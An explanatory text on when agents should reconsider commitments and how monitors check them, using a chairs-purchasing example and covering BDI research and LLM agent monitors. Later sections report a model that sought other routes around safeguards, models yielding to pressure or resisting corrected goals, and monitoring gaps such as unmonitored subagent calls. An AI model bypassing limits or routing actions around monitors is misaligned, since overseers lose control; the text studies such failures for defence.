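Single-minded and open-minded agents differ when a commitment can still be met but nobody needs it any more. Suppose the letter never came, and Dana writes on Thursday that she has canceled Friday's meeting and doesn't want the chairs. A single-minded agent continues because it can still have the chairs ready by Friday, while an open-minded agent stops if Dana's message changes its goals. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal is single-minded in this sense, since it ends only in success or impossibility. They also defined a relativized version, which the agent may drop when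 a stated reason for it no longer holds.

Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent holds an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it comes to believe that it has succeeded, so their logic implies that it will eventually believe this, whether or not it is true. If the agent's beliefs are always true, it will also succeed, but Rao and Georgeff concede that real agents have difficulty meeting that condition. This is a reason for a monitor to look for outside evidence before accepting an agent's report that a commitment is complete.

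An agent can also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. The purchasing agent would then stop buying chairs if Dana no longer wanted them, but it wouldn't keep comparing shops once it had chosen one.

### How often to replan

The three strategies determine when an agent should give up an intention, but not how often it should check whether to do so. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated robot in a changing environment for studying such questions. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version, in which the agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear on their own.

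Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long the agent took to plan, since the world keeps changing while the agent plans. They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, one that replanned after every four steps, and a bold one that finished its whole plan before replanning.

If a step takes one unit of time, a plan takes p units and the agent replans after every k steps, then reaching a hole n steps away takes

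n + p × ⌈n/k⌉

units, where ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up. For a hole ten steps away, that gives:

| Planning cost | Bold | Every four steps | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 | 22 | 50 |

When each round of planning takes 4 units of time, the cautious agent spends 40 of its 50 units planning, and the hole may well be gone before the agent arrives.

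These figures assume that nothing changes on the way. If the hole disappears after five units, each agent has by then made its plan and taken one step. The bold agent wastes its other nine steps. The four-step agent wastes three, because it finds out only after its fourth step. The cautious agent wastes none, because it is about to replan.

Bold agents did better when planning took a long time, and cautious agents did relatively better as the world changed faster. Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned if its target vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents throughout. It spent time planning only when it had to, and it never walked to a hole that was no longer there.

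But these agents saw the whole grid perfectly and without spending any time on it, so they noticed at once when a target vanished. The purchasing agent learns of a delay only if the supplier writes or if it asks, and asking takes time. Rao and Georgeff state the same assumption explicitly in 1995, saying that an agent can limit how often it reconsiders if it can detect significant changes instantly. An office agent that reacts to changes therefore also needs a schedule for checking for them.

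#### A replication in a richer world

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment with a task that gave the agent more to reason about. The agent had to carry tiles to holes, build stockpiles and keep enough fuel, and it earned more for tiles that matched a hole's shape. A committed agent in this version filters its options by ignoring new ones that conflict with its current plan, unless they look important enough to override the filter.

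Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. More committed agents generally did better, although beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent had the higher average at every rate, and the gap was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

The advantage of ignoring new options was largest at moderate rates of change. In a slow world, few new options appear, and an agent has plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, an agent that stops to consider every option falls further behind. At still higher speeds, an agent can complete only a small share of its tasks, so ignoring a good option does more harm. In the fastest world, both agents did badly.

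The same pattern could hold for a purchasing agent, but the Tileworld can't show where that agent's peak would be. That depends on how long the agent takes to plan and how often prices, stock and instructions change.

### Reconsidering only when it may change the plan

All of these agents follow a policy that the researcher chose in advance. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes an ideal agent as one that reconsiders its intentions whenever doing so would change them, and only then. An agent can't follow this rule exactly, because it would have to know the result of deliberating before it began.

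Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, replace that knowledge with an estimate. They treat deliberation as one more action the agent could take:

value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent

The agent deliberates if this is positive and otherwise carries on with its plan. In their Tileworld, the agent continues as long as

distance to its target < average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes

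Suppose the average distance is 12 squares and the target is 5 squares away. If the agent estimates that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated, the right side is 12/2 = 6, so it keeps going. With three new holes, the right side is 4, and it stops to reconsider because one of them is probably closer than the target.

Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20-by-20 grid. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored highest at every rate of change. The bold agent outscored the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but scored lower when it changed quickly. As planning took longer, the adaptive agent fell to about the bold agent's score, though it needed far fewer steps.

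The adaptive agent also became *less* committed as planning took longer, which is surprising, because boldness is useful when planning is slow. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a longer planning period. Their formula for the Tileworld may also contribute, because it leaves out planning time, although their general theory includes it. They also told the agent how often holes appear and kept that rate constant within each world, so the agent didn't have to learn it.

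#### A robot at a closed door

A sharp drop in the adequacy of its route can prompt an agent to reconsider its intentions, as Parsons and colleagues show with a simulated robot, Milou. Milou has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory, and its navigation system continually rates how adequate the current route is, from 0 to 1.

Milou heads for room A first because it is closer, but the door is closed and the rating drops to 0. The navigation system finds another way in through a cluttered corridor, rated only 0.2, so Milou reconsiders and goes to room B instead. When it returns, the door to A is still closed and the rating drops again. This time it has nothing else to do first, so it takes the corridor.

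The same drop led to a change of plan the first time but not the second. A warning sign is therefore a reason to deliberate, but the agent still has to decide whether to change anything. Milou's ratings also don't detect opportunities. If somebody opened a door that offered a shortcut, the robot's current route would be as adequate as before, so the ratings would not prompt it to reconsider.

### The chairs after the letter

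On Wednesday morning, the purchasing agent has already ordered the chairs, and nothing has changed since. Suppose a new search of all the shops costs €1 in computing and a better plan would be worth €60 to Dana. If the search has a 1% chance of changing the plan, it is worth €0.60 on average, which is less than it costs, so the agent should keep its plan. Once the supplier's letter arrives, the chance might be 50%. The search is then worth €30 on average, and the agent should do it immediately.

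The agent doesn't need to estimate these chances every hour. If it has recorded that the plan for c2 depends on b3, and b3 on b1 and b2, a monitor can watch those beliefs and prompt the agent to reconsider when one of them no longer holds. Schut and Wooldridge describe a similar method by Veloso and colleagues, which monitors the features of the world that a plan depends on. They point out that choosing those features requires domain knowledge.

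It makes sense for the agent to reconsider the means before the end:

1. **Look for another way to keep c2.** It can ask about a courier, a second shop or chairs it could borrow.
2. **Check each option against the other commitments.** The second shop's price of €640 is possible only with Dana's approval, because of c1.
3. **If nothing works, stop planning for Friday.** The agent should also move or cancel whatever depends on the date, such as the assembler.
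4. **Ask Dana what she wants instead.** Dropping the plan doesn't end the promise.

Timing affects the order of these steps. If Dana leaves at five o'clock and nobody can reach her until Monday, the agent should write to her before it finishes its search. It may not yet know whether c2 is impossible, but she is the only person who can approve the €640.

### Language models that settle too early

Language-model agents now use versions of the same policies. One prompt in *Learning When to Plan* (2025) has a model make a new plan at fixed intervals, much like the agent that replanned after four steps. *PreFlect* (2026) is closer to the bold agent that reacts when its target vanishes. Its agent replans when progress stalls or a condition the plan needs no longer holds, and it first has to identify why the old plan stopped working. This relies on the model to detect the problem, which is a weakness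 when the evidence is indirect.

How much an agent has to reconsider also depends on what its plan assumed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes *conservative* planning, which relies only on facts the agent has observed or its task description states, from *aggressive* planning, which may also rely on facts it hasn't observed. A conservative purchasing agent would wait for a dispatch notice before booking an assembler, while an aggressive one would book immediately because it expects the chairs on Friday. The aggressive agent is more likely to get a slot that day, but it has more to cancel after the letter.

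A model may also settle on an interpretation early and fail to revise it when it should. Mehta and Datta (2026) call this premature commitment in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. At the third step, they either added nothing, added neutral filler text, or told the model to commit to a reasoning strategy. They measured how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question, using the standard deviation divided by the mean.

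| Addition at step three | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler and by 15% compared with adding nothing, but the 15% reduction was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There was no evidence that the instruction improved accuracy. Mehta and Datta advise against using it as a general fix because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

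They also compared the model's internal activity across runs. When the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, its activity at the fourth step was about as similar between runs as when it answered correctly (0.93 and 0.90, where 1 means identical). A monitor that treated agreement between runs as a sign of truth would therefore accept these wrong answers along with the correct ones.

However, the number of consistently wrong answers may be too high. By one count, the model got 23 questions wrong in all ten runs, which would limit its accuracy to 77%. But the same model scored 92% in the experiment with the added text, where Mehta and Datta matched answers more leniently, so some of the "wrong" answers may have differed from the reference answer only in wording.

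The similarity may also come simply from the retrieved documents, because runs that retrieved similar documents had similar internal activity and took similar numbers of steps. The study compares separate runs, so it does not show an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its mind. It shows that a model can settle on a wrong answer, but not how often settling early causes the error.

### Giving in and holding out

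When a user objects to an answer that an agent has settled on, the agent can fail by giving up a correct answer or by keeping a wrong one. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a second model challenged false beliefs, so giving in was the correct response. To test whether a model gives in too easily, we also need objections that are wrong.

It isn't enough to count how often a model changes its mind. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *s* the share of right answers that the model abandons under pressure, and *t* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Afterwards, the share of right answers is

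a(1 − s) + (1 − a)t

Suppose a model starts with 80% of its answers right. Under pressure to reconsider, it abandons 15% of its right answers and corrects 50% of its wrong ones, so it ends with 68% + 10% = 78% right. The model was over three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but the pressure still made it slightly less accurate because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

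An objection can be good evidence even without an argument. Suppose the purchasing agent is right 80% of the time, and Dana objects to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, she objects to 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones, so an answer she objects to has only a 40% chance of being right. It is then reasonable for the agent to change its answer or check again.

If the user then repeats the objection, the agent learns something only if she is more likely to repeat it when she is right than when she is wrong. If she always repeats her objections, the chance that she is right stays at 40% however often she does so. Similarly, a user who objects to every answer gives the agent no information about whether a particular answer is wrong. An agent that keeps its position after the first objection but changes it after the third identical one is therefore responding to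 pressure.

An agent that gives in whenever a message challenges its commitments still has consistent beliefs after each one, so a monitor that checks only its current beliefs will find no contradiction.

### Tests for a justified change

A monitor that sees a changed commitment has to work out whether the agent had good reason to change it, drifted away from it or gave in to pressure. Four questions help:

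- **Is there a recorded reason?** The agent should record the reason before it acts on the change. Otherwise it can make up an explanation afterwards.
- **Is there new evidence?** The reason should name something in the trace that the agent didn't have when it last deliberated, such as the supplier's letter. A repeated demand doesn't count.
- **Did somebody with authority agree?** The monitor compares the sender's identity with the creditor on the commitment's record.
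- **Did the agent notify the people who rely on the promise?** Dana needs to know about a new date, and so does the assembler.

Not every change needs all four. An agent can change a belief because of evidence without anyone's permission, and Dana can change her own spending limit without giving any evidence. Changing a promise that has become impossible to keep requires both new evidence and Dana's agreement.

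| What happens | Reason recorded | New evidence | Authority | Notice | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter arrives, Dana agrees to Monday, and the agent tells the assembler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Justified |
| The letter arrives, and the agent closes c2 without telling anyone | Yes | Yes | No | No | The new belief is justified, but c2 is still open |
| Dana raises the daily limit to €700 | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Not needed | Justified |
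| A colleague says for the third time that the limit doesn't matter, and the agent spends €640 | Yes | No | No | No | The agent gave in |
| Spending at the cheapest shop falls by four points a week | No | No | No | No | Drift |

An ordinary program can check much of this by comparing times, confirming that the letter exists and looking up who may approve a purchase. It can't determine whether the letter justifies the change or even influenced it, so for important changes we can rerun the decision without the letter.

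The tests can also be too strict. If the assembler calls to say the building is on fire, the agent should cancel the visit before it writes down a reason or asks Dana. In an emergency, the agent can act first and complete the record afterwards, but the monitor should have a person review the case to keep the agent from using "emergency" as an excuse to skip the other tests.

### Staying open to correction

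An agent that resists all changes to its commitments also resists correction. A blindly committed agent would ignore Dana's cancellation, and so would a single-minded one as long as Friday was still possible. A monitor that compares every action with the original commitment can make this worse, because it will report a violation when the agent follows a new instruction.

In the trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, two models that resisted outside pressure also kept their old goal when the instructions changed. Others resisted the same pressure but switched to the new goal, so at least in that simulation, an agent can resist pressure and still accept correction.

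To be both, the agent has to respond to who is asking for the change, not how forcefully they ask. The release field in c2's record makes stopping at Dana's request consistent with the promise. When she changes the goal, the monitor should update its baseline and keep the old version so people can see what changed.

If the agent accepts anyone's correction, a fraudster can lift the spending limit by claiming to correct a mistake. But if it accepts only Dana's, nobody can correct the limit after she leaves the company. The record therefore needs to name someone who can act in her place. Singh's definition allows this, because it lets the group as well as the creditor release a commitment.

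How much proof the agent needs also depends on how much harm the request could do. If a colleague asks it to hold an order, it can usually wait while it checks with Dana, because an hour's delay does little harm and she can still approve the order afterwards. If the same colleague asks it to ignore the €500 limit, the agent should refuse until she agrees, because the money may be hard to recover. But if anyone can stop any order indefinitely, a careless or hostile colleague can make the agent miss every deadline. The pause should therefore expire unless somebody with authority confirms it, and Dana should hear about it as soon as it begins.

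## Putting the parts together in one monitor

A monitor that can pause an agent's actions also needs a rule for when to pause them. The pseudocode below combines the records and checks from earlier sections with a set of repairs and a graded response that ranges from logging a conflict to calling a person.

```
BELIEFS       statement, source, time, justifications, in or out
COMMITMENTS   debtor, creditor, condition, action, deadline, release
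TRACE         every message, tool call and tool result, with its time

for each event e (message, tool call, tool result or clock tick):
    add e to TRACE
    add any new belief or commitment to its store, with e as source
    repeat up to 10 times:
        k = first conflict not yet handled, from these checks in order:
            belief     beliefs that cannot all be true
            outlook    an open commitment that no known plan can keep
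            action     a proposed call that would break a commitment
            message    a draft that contradicts a belief or a plan
            deadline   a commitment still unmet at its deadline
            drift      behavior too far from the original goal
        if there is no k: wait for the next event
        find the conflict set behind k and the source of each member
        repair(k); respond(k); mark k as handled
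    if conflicts remain: pause the agent and call a person

repair(k):
    belief     suspend the least trusted members and what rests on them
    outlook    have the agent plan again, but keep the commitment open
    action     hold the call
    message    hold the draft until the agent corrects it
    deadline   record the violation
    drift      put the original goal back into the context

respond(k), using the first line that applies:
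    only a person can settle k                call that person
    the next step is hard to undo             pause the action
    the trace gives no reason for the step    ask the agent to explain
    otherwise                                 log k and the repair
```

The belief check comes first because the outlook check depends on its result. The outlook check extends van Zee and colleagues' coherence test to promises the agent has made to others. The monitor stops after ten passes because one repair can cause the next conflict, and the process could otherwise take too long.

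### The chairs from Wednesday to Friday

Suppose the second shop still has chairs for €640 and Dana is in the office until five on Wednesday. The agent trusts b1 and b2 equally, and trusts the supplier's letter more than either. The last column shows a simpler monitor with only the action and deadline checks.

| Time | Event | Full monitor | Action and deadline checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 15:10 | The letter (n) arrives | The belief check finds that b1, b2 and n conflict. The agent suspends b1 and b2, and b3 goes out. | Nothing |
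| Wed 15:11 | Second pass | The outlook check finds that only the €640 order could save c2, and that c1 forbids it without approval. The monitor calls Dana. | Nothing |
| Wed 15:30 | The agent tries to place the €640 order before Dana replies | The action check holds the order. | The action check holds the order. |
| Wed 16:15 | The agent drafts a message telling the assembler to come on Friday | The message check holds the draft. | Nothing |
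| Fri 18:00 | Dana never replied, and there are no chairs | The deadline check reports that the agent has broken c2. | The deadline check reports that the agent has broken c2. |

The full monitor warns about c2 almost 51 hours before the simpler one reports it. On Wednesday Dana can still approve the order, agree to Monday or borrow chairs from another office.

The early warning depends on the agent accepting n. If it distrusts the letter and keeps b3, the outlook check finds nothing wrong, so the agent should ask the supplier to confirm. The check also covers only the plans the agent knows about. If a courier could have collected the chairs on Thursday and the agent didn't know it, the warning to Dana was premature, though that usually does less harm than missing a deadline.

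### Turning a missing event into a contradiction

In every case so far, the supplier has sent a message. If it sends nothing, no message will contradict b3, and even the full monitor may report nothing until Friday.

The metacognitive loop, which Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, proposed in 2005, addresses this by having the agent record what it expects. Suppose the purchasing agent expects a dispatch notice by noon on Thursday. At noon it adds "the notice has arrived" to its beliefs. Its inbox shows no notice, so it now holds a direct contradiction, a day before the deadline. The loop then has three stages:

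1. **Note.** The agent detects the contradiction between what it expected and what it observed.
2. **Assess.** It compares the problem with a list of known types, each with its own possible responses. For a missing notice, the first might be to call the supplier. If no type fits, it can ask for help, try something at random, put the task on hold, give up or ignore the problem.
3. **Guide.** It carries out the response and watches whether it works. If not, that is a new problem to assess.

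Anderson and Perlis give the example of a satellite whose controllers told it to turn away from Earth but forgot to tell it to turn back. Its antenna then pointed the wrong way, so they couldn't send the missing command. A general expectation of frequent contact with Earth would have given the satellite a reason to turn back, even though nobody had foreseen this mistake.

In Anderson and Perlis's design, the agent resolves contradictions as part of its ordinary reasoning, whereas a truth maintenance system uses a separate process. The design uses active logic, in which each inference takes one time step. If the agent holds both P and ¬P at step *i*, it adds the statement Contra(*i*, P, ¬P) at step *i* + 1. It can reason about that statement like any other, for example by deciding to use neither P nor ¬P for now. Active logic also avoids the problem that everything follows from a contradiction,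 because only the conclusions the agent has actually drawn can affect what it does.

#### When it is better to do nothing

*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) tested the idea on programs that learn by trial and error. Each program moved around an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. They tried 22 changes, with 20 runs of each.

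An ordinary learner did worse after larger changes. A crude monitor, which made the program relearn everything after three failed expectations, helped after large changes, but such drastic corrections could make performance worse after small ones. The best monitor overall could also ignore a problem or make a small adjustment, although it did less well after medium-sized changes. These results support a graded response, but they come from a very simple world and a program that had no promises to keep. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) found that researchers had shown this kind of self-monitoring to be useful only in limited domains.

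A monitor based on expectations also misses changes that help the agent. If the second shop cuts its price to €450, the agent could buy there without Dana's approval, but the monitor won't detect this because none of the agent's expectations has failed.

### What Gödel's theorem limits

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers formal theories that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory is consistent, it can't prove that it is. Some people object, based on this theorem, that no agent can check its own consistency.

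A monitor only has to check whether the statements in its ledger can all be true together, which doesn't require that kind of proof. The ledger is finite, so a program can try every combination of true and false. For b1, b2 and n there are eight. With more statements the search may be slow, but it always ends. Dates and spending totals can take infinitely many values, but if the rules only add and compare whole numbers, there is still a method that always gives an answer.

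Anderson and Perlis point out that consistency is undecidable in a sufficiently expressive language, so no program can give the right answer for every set of statements. They therefore look only for direct contradictions, P and ¬P, as these come up. Such a check finds nothing wrong with b1, b2 and n until the agent concludes b3 and notices that it conflicts with n.

A developer can avoid undecidability by restricting what goes into the ledger, for example to fixed statements about named orders, dates and amounts, but a "satisfiable" result then applies only to those records.

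### Monitoring the reasoning itself

The loop can monitor the agent's reasoning as well as the outside world. MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture, has one cycle for each. In the lower cycle, the agent perceives, interprets and evaluates its situation, then chooses a goal, plans and acts. The upper cycle reads a trace of the lower cycle and can change how the lower cycle works.

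Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, describe what they call the first complete implementation of the upper cycle. It compares the trace with expectations that have three parts:

(mental state before, mental action, mental state after)

For example, an agent that has a goal before it plans should have a plan afterwards. If it doesn't, its reasoning has gone wrong, whatever is happening in the world.

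The main example is a gardening agent that sprays weedkiller on invasive plants and finds that a native plant next to them has died. In the lower cycle, the dead plant is an ordinary failed expectation. If the agent can't explain the death, a second expectation fails, namely that its explanation step will produce an explanation. The upper cycle can then set a goal of learning the missing fact, that the spray also kills neighboring plants.

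The upper cycle has three kinds of response, and each could apply after the supplier's letter if the purchasing agent fails to find a new plan:

| What MIDCA changes | With the chairs |
|---|---|
| The method of reasoning | Adapt an old plan instead of building one from scratch |
| The goal | Aim for Monday instead of Friday |
| The agent's knowledge | Find out which couriers collect from the supplier |

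Changing the goal to Monday would still leave c2 open.

Fan and Lan write that MIDCA's distinctive contribution is to give monitoring causal authority over planning and execution. Logging "no plan found" doesn't give monitoring that authority if nothing in the agent responds to the log. But MIDCA runs a full upper cycle after each of the lower cycle's six phases, and Cox and colleagues caution that this kind of monitoring adds considerable overhead and doesn't always help.

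### Springdrift

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) applies similar ideas to language-model agents that run for weeks. Before each turn, the software inserts a short status report into the model's context, listing the time, overdue jobs, recent successes and failures, and any sub-agents in trouble. The agent therefore gets this information without having to decide to check on itself or make a tool call. Separate gates inspect incoming messages, tool calls and finished replies.

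A gate first asks a language model to score several features of a message or action. Each feature has an importance and a magnitude, which measures how far the action departs from what the operator wants. For *n* features, the total is

D′ = Σ (importance × magnitude) / (highest importance × highest magnitude × n)

For example, an email to an outsider that contains internal web addresses and technical terms scores 64/125 = 0.51 on five features, with a maximum of 5 on each scale. The email agent rejects anything scoring 0.50 or more, so it blocks the message. Under the default limit of 0.55, the score alone would only require changes. The score also depends on which features the gate includes. If it included three more on which the email was perfect, the score would fall to 64/200 = 0.32, and even the email agent would only require changes.

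#### What the exhaustive tests show

If the score reaches a lower threshold, normally 0.35, fixed rules compare the request with the agent's standing norms. Each norm has one of 14 priority levels (such as legal or professional) and one of three strengths, and is marked as possible or impossible to follow. That makes 14 × 3 × 2 = 84 kinds of norm and 84 × 84 = 7,056 pairs.

Brady tested every pair. The rules always gave an answer, gave the same answer for the same pair, and never favored a norm less after he had made it stronger. Few safety rules have been shown to do as much, but Brady states that the test doesn't measure end-to-end safety. A language model still has to turn an email into scores and norms, and if it misreads the email, the rules will give a consistent answer based on the wrong input.

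The tests also don't show that the rules work as described. A norm that is impossible to follow is supposed to carry no weight. Half of the 84 norms are impossible, so three-quarters of all pairs contain at least one, but the rule for impossible norms applied in exactly half of all pairs. The program may be checking only one norm in each pair.

Brady also interprets one rule in two ways across the worked examples. In the first, a user asks the agent to send a client a report that nobody has reviewed. A legal-level norm outranks the request, so the rule prohibits sending the report. In the second, a user asks for research on regulation. A legal-level norm outranks that request too, but the rule doesn't apply, supposedly because it covers only requests that override the norm. On that reading, the rule wouldn't have prohibited sending the unreviewed report either.

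#### What happened in use

The evidence about behavior comes from one agent that worked for one operator over 23 days. Of the gates' 4,835 decisions, 594 required changes and 1,208 were rejections, together 37% of the total. Brady attributes the high rate to continuing development, including changes to the thresholds. Without a count of how many of these decisions were right, we can't tell how much of the 37% was useful.

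On April 5, 2026, a bug made the gate for finished replies reject all of them, including single-word acknowledgments. The status report revealed the problem through its "desperation" score, which is calculated from retries and rejections and rose from 0% to 80% in two turns. Brady points out that such scores depend only on visible trouble, so they stay low if the agent produces clean-looking work while something is wrong underneath.

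The agent also diagnosed several faults in its own software, such as records of its turns that never closed. Brady chose these episodes as illustrations, so they show that the agent can diagnose such faults but not how often its diagnoses are correct.

### Inside the agent, beside it or outside it

The checks can run in the agent's own model, in a second model or in an ordinary program.

| Where the check runs | What it can read | Cost | Errors it shares with the agent |
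|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Its context and the memories it has retrieved | Some extra text per turn | Nearly all, including a misread letter or a missing memory |
| A second model | Whatever parts of the trace the harness sends it, including prose | An extra model call per check | Misreadings common to both models, and anything misleading in the text they both read |
| An outside program | Recorded fields, such as the tool, the amount and the time | Very little once somebody has written the rules | None of the model's misreadings, unless a model fills in the fields |

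Springdrift's agent found a fault that shows the weakness of the first position. A sub-agent could put questions into the main agent's input as if they came from the operator. The records the main agent used to inspect itself showed these exchanges as normal user messages, so it suspected a problem only because the conversations were odd. A program outside the agent that logged each message's sender could have caught the fault directly.

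Brady asks how we know that a language model doing the checking hasn't been compromised too. Springdrift partly addresses this by testing the model before relying on it. For each request that needs screening, it puts fresh random codes into the context and checks whether the model leaks them or follows planted instructions. This can reveal a hijacked model, but not one that simply misreads a letter.

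A second model helps only as far as its errors differ from the agent's. Suppose the agent and the second model each misread one in 20 supplier messages. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same message only about once in 400. If the second model is a copy of the first and reads the same text, that figure may stay close to one in 20. A different model, or one that reads the original message instead of the agent's summary, should do better, but how much better is uncertain because it depends on how much the errors overlap.

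By contrast, an outside program's errors come mostly from the person who wrote its rules, but it can't judge prose, and somebody has to adapt it to each agent. *Cadence* (2026) describes this trade-off for coding agents. One system, LivePlan, assigns each action to a stage of the work and looks for skipped stages, stalled stages and loops. It is fast and precise but detects only the patterns its developers defined. Another system, Wink, has a language model read the trace at fixed intervals, which covers more kinds of mistake and carries over more easily to other agents.

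It makes sense to use all three for the purchasing agent. An outside program adds up the spending for c1, a second model compares the agent's emails with its beliefs, and the agent itself gets the first chance to explain a conflict.

### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if real contradictions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 contradict its beliefs or commitments. The monitor detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other actions:

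- Real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8

That makes about 209 alerts, and fewer than one in 20 is real. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the setup at a time.

| Setup | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| Detects every contradiction | 10 | 199.8 | 4.8% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal actions | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
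| Cheap filter first | 9.3 | 20.0 | 32% |

Reducing false alarms changes the share much more than improving detection, which hardly affects it. The filter in the last row is a simple test, such as "does this action spend money, send a message or delete something?" It lets through 98% of the contradictions and 10% of the normal actions, so the check that needs more compute runs on about 1,009 actions instead of 10,000.

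The filter row is based on the assumption that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the false alarms from the second, more compute-intensive check all concern payments, and the filter lets every payment through, the filter still saves computing time but removes none of the 200 false alerts. The filter also limits how many contradictions the monitor can detect, because the second check never examines what the filter drops.

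The false-positive rate can be higher than the assumed 2%. *AgentTracer* (2026) tested a check of whether agents' steps matched what their users wanted, using 100 runs without any attack. The check wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. At that rate, the example would produce about 352 false alerts, and under 3% of all alerts would be real.

Yet a manual review of the 38 steps flagged in that test found that 25 were real departures from the user's intention. Such departures made up about 6% of all steps in the test, compared with 0.1% of the actions in the example. A developer therefore can't judge a monitor by its false-alarm rate without also estimating how common real problems are in the agent's work.

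#### Matching the response to the alert

Anderson and colleagues give a condition for when monitoring improves performance, leaving aside the cost of running it:

D × V > F × I

D is the number of true detections, V the average value of a true detection, F the number of false alarms and I the average loss from a false alarm. With D = 9.5 and F = 199.8, V has to be more than 21 times I for the monitor's benefits to outweigh its losses. If Dana spends five minutes on each false alarm, each true detection has to save her more than an hour and three-quarters on average.

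The same reasoning applies to a single alert. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, a response is worthwhile when *p*V > (1 − *p*)I, which means

p > I / (I + V)

Suppose responding to a real contradiction prevents a €90 loss, and calling Dana about a false one wastes €10 of her time. The monitor should then call her only when the chance that the contradiction is real is above 10%. Asking the agent to explain costs €0.10, so it is worthwhile when that chance is above about 0.1%, provided the answer would lead the agent to correct a real error. An average alert from the first row of the table has a 4.5% chance of being real, so the monitor should ask the agent but not call Dana. After the cheap filter, an average alert is likely enough to be real to justify calling her.

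Each response should therefore have its own threshold. The threshold for pausing an action should be lower when the action is hard to undo, because V is larger. An exact rule, such as the running total for c1, doesn't need such an estimate.

Requiring evidence from several steps can also reduce false alarms. AgentTracer attributes a suspicious action to an attack only if it can trace a chain of departures back to outside content, such as a web page, so one mistaken flag in the middle of a run is not enough to conclude that there was an attack. Similarly, the purchasing monitor could call Dana about a doubtful email only if the email also conflicts with a recorded belief.

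### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company used internally for long tasks. When a safeguard stopped the model, it sometimes kept looking for another way to reach its goal. Checks on individual actions missed some of this, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The two €320 orders are a simple case of the same problem. A running total catches them, but somebody has to know in advance what to add up.

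OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring access to a limited group, it trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It doesn't give a detection or false-alarm rate. The replays covered known failures, so they can't show how well the monitor handles new ones. They also didn't always follow the same path as the original runs, which makes before-and-after comparisons less certain.

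OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has kept adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The arithmetic above suggests why this matters: a model on a long task takes many normal steps for each harmful one. OpenAI also says it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but the count would not include any circumvention that both the monitor and the users missed.

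A monitor also has to receive the agent's actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a pilot study in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring didn't cover traffic outside the coding tool Claude Code and missed all calls to subagents. Developers don't currently disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor.

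Gaps like these lower the detection rate. If a monitor detects 95% of contradictions in the traffic it reads but reads only 80% of the traffic, it detects about 76% overall, assuming that contradictions are equally common in the traffic it doesn't read. The rate could fall further if an agent learns where the gap is, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators test whether agents can make their own traffic bypass the monitor. The purchasing agent could also create such a gap unintentionally. If it hands the second €320 order to a subagent whose calls never reach the monitor, the monitor's total for the day stays at €320, and it reports that the agent has kept c1.
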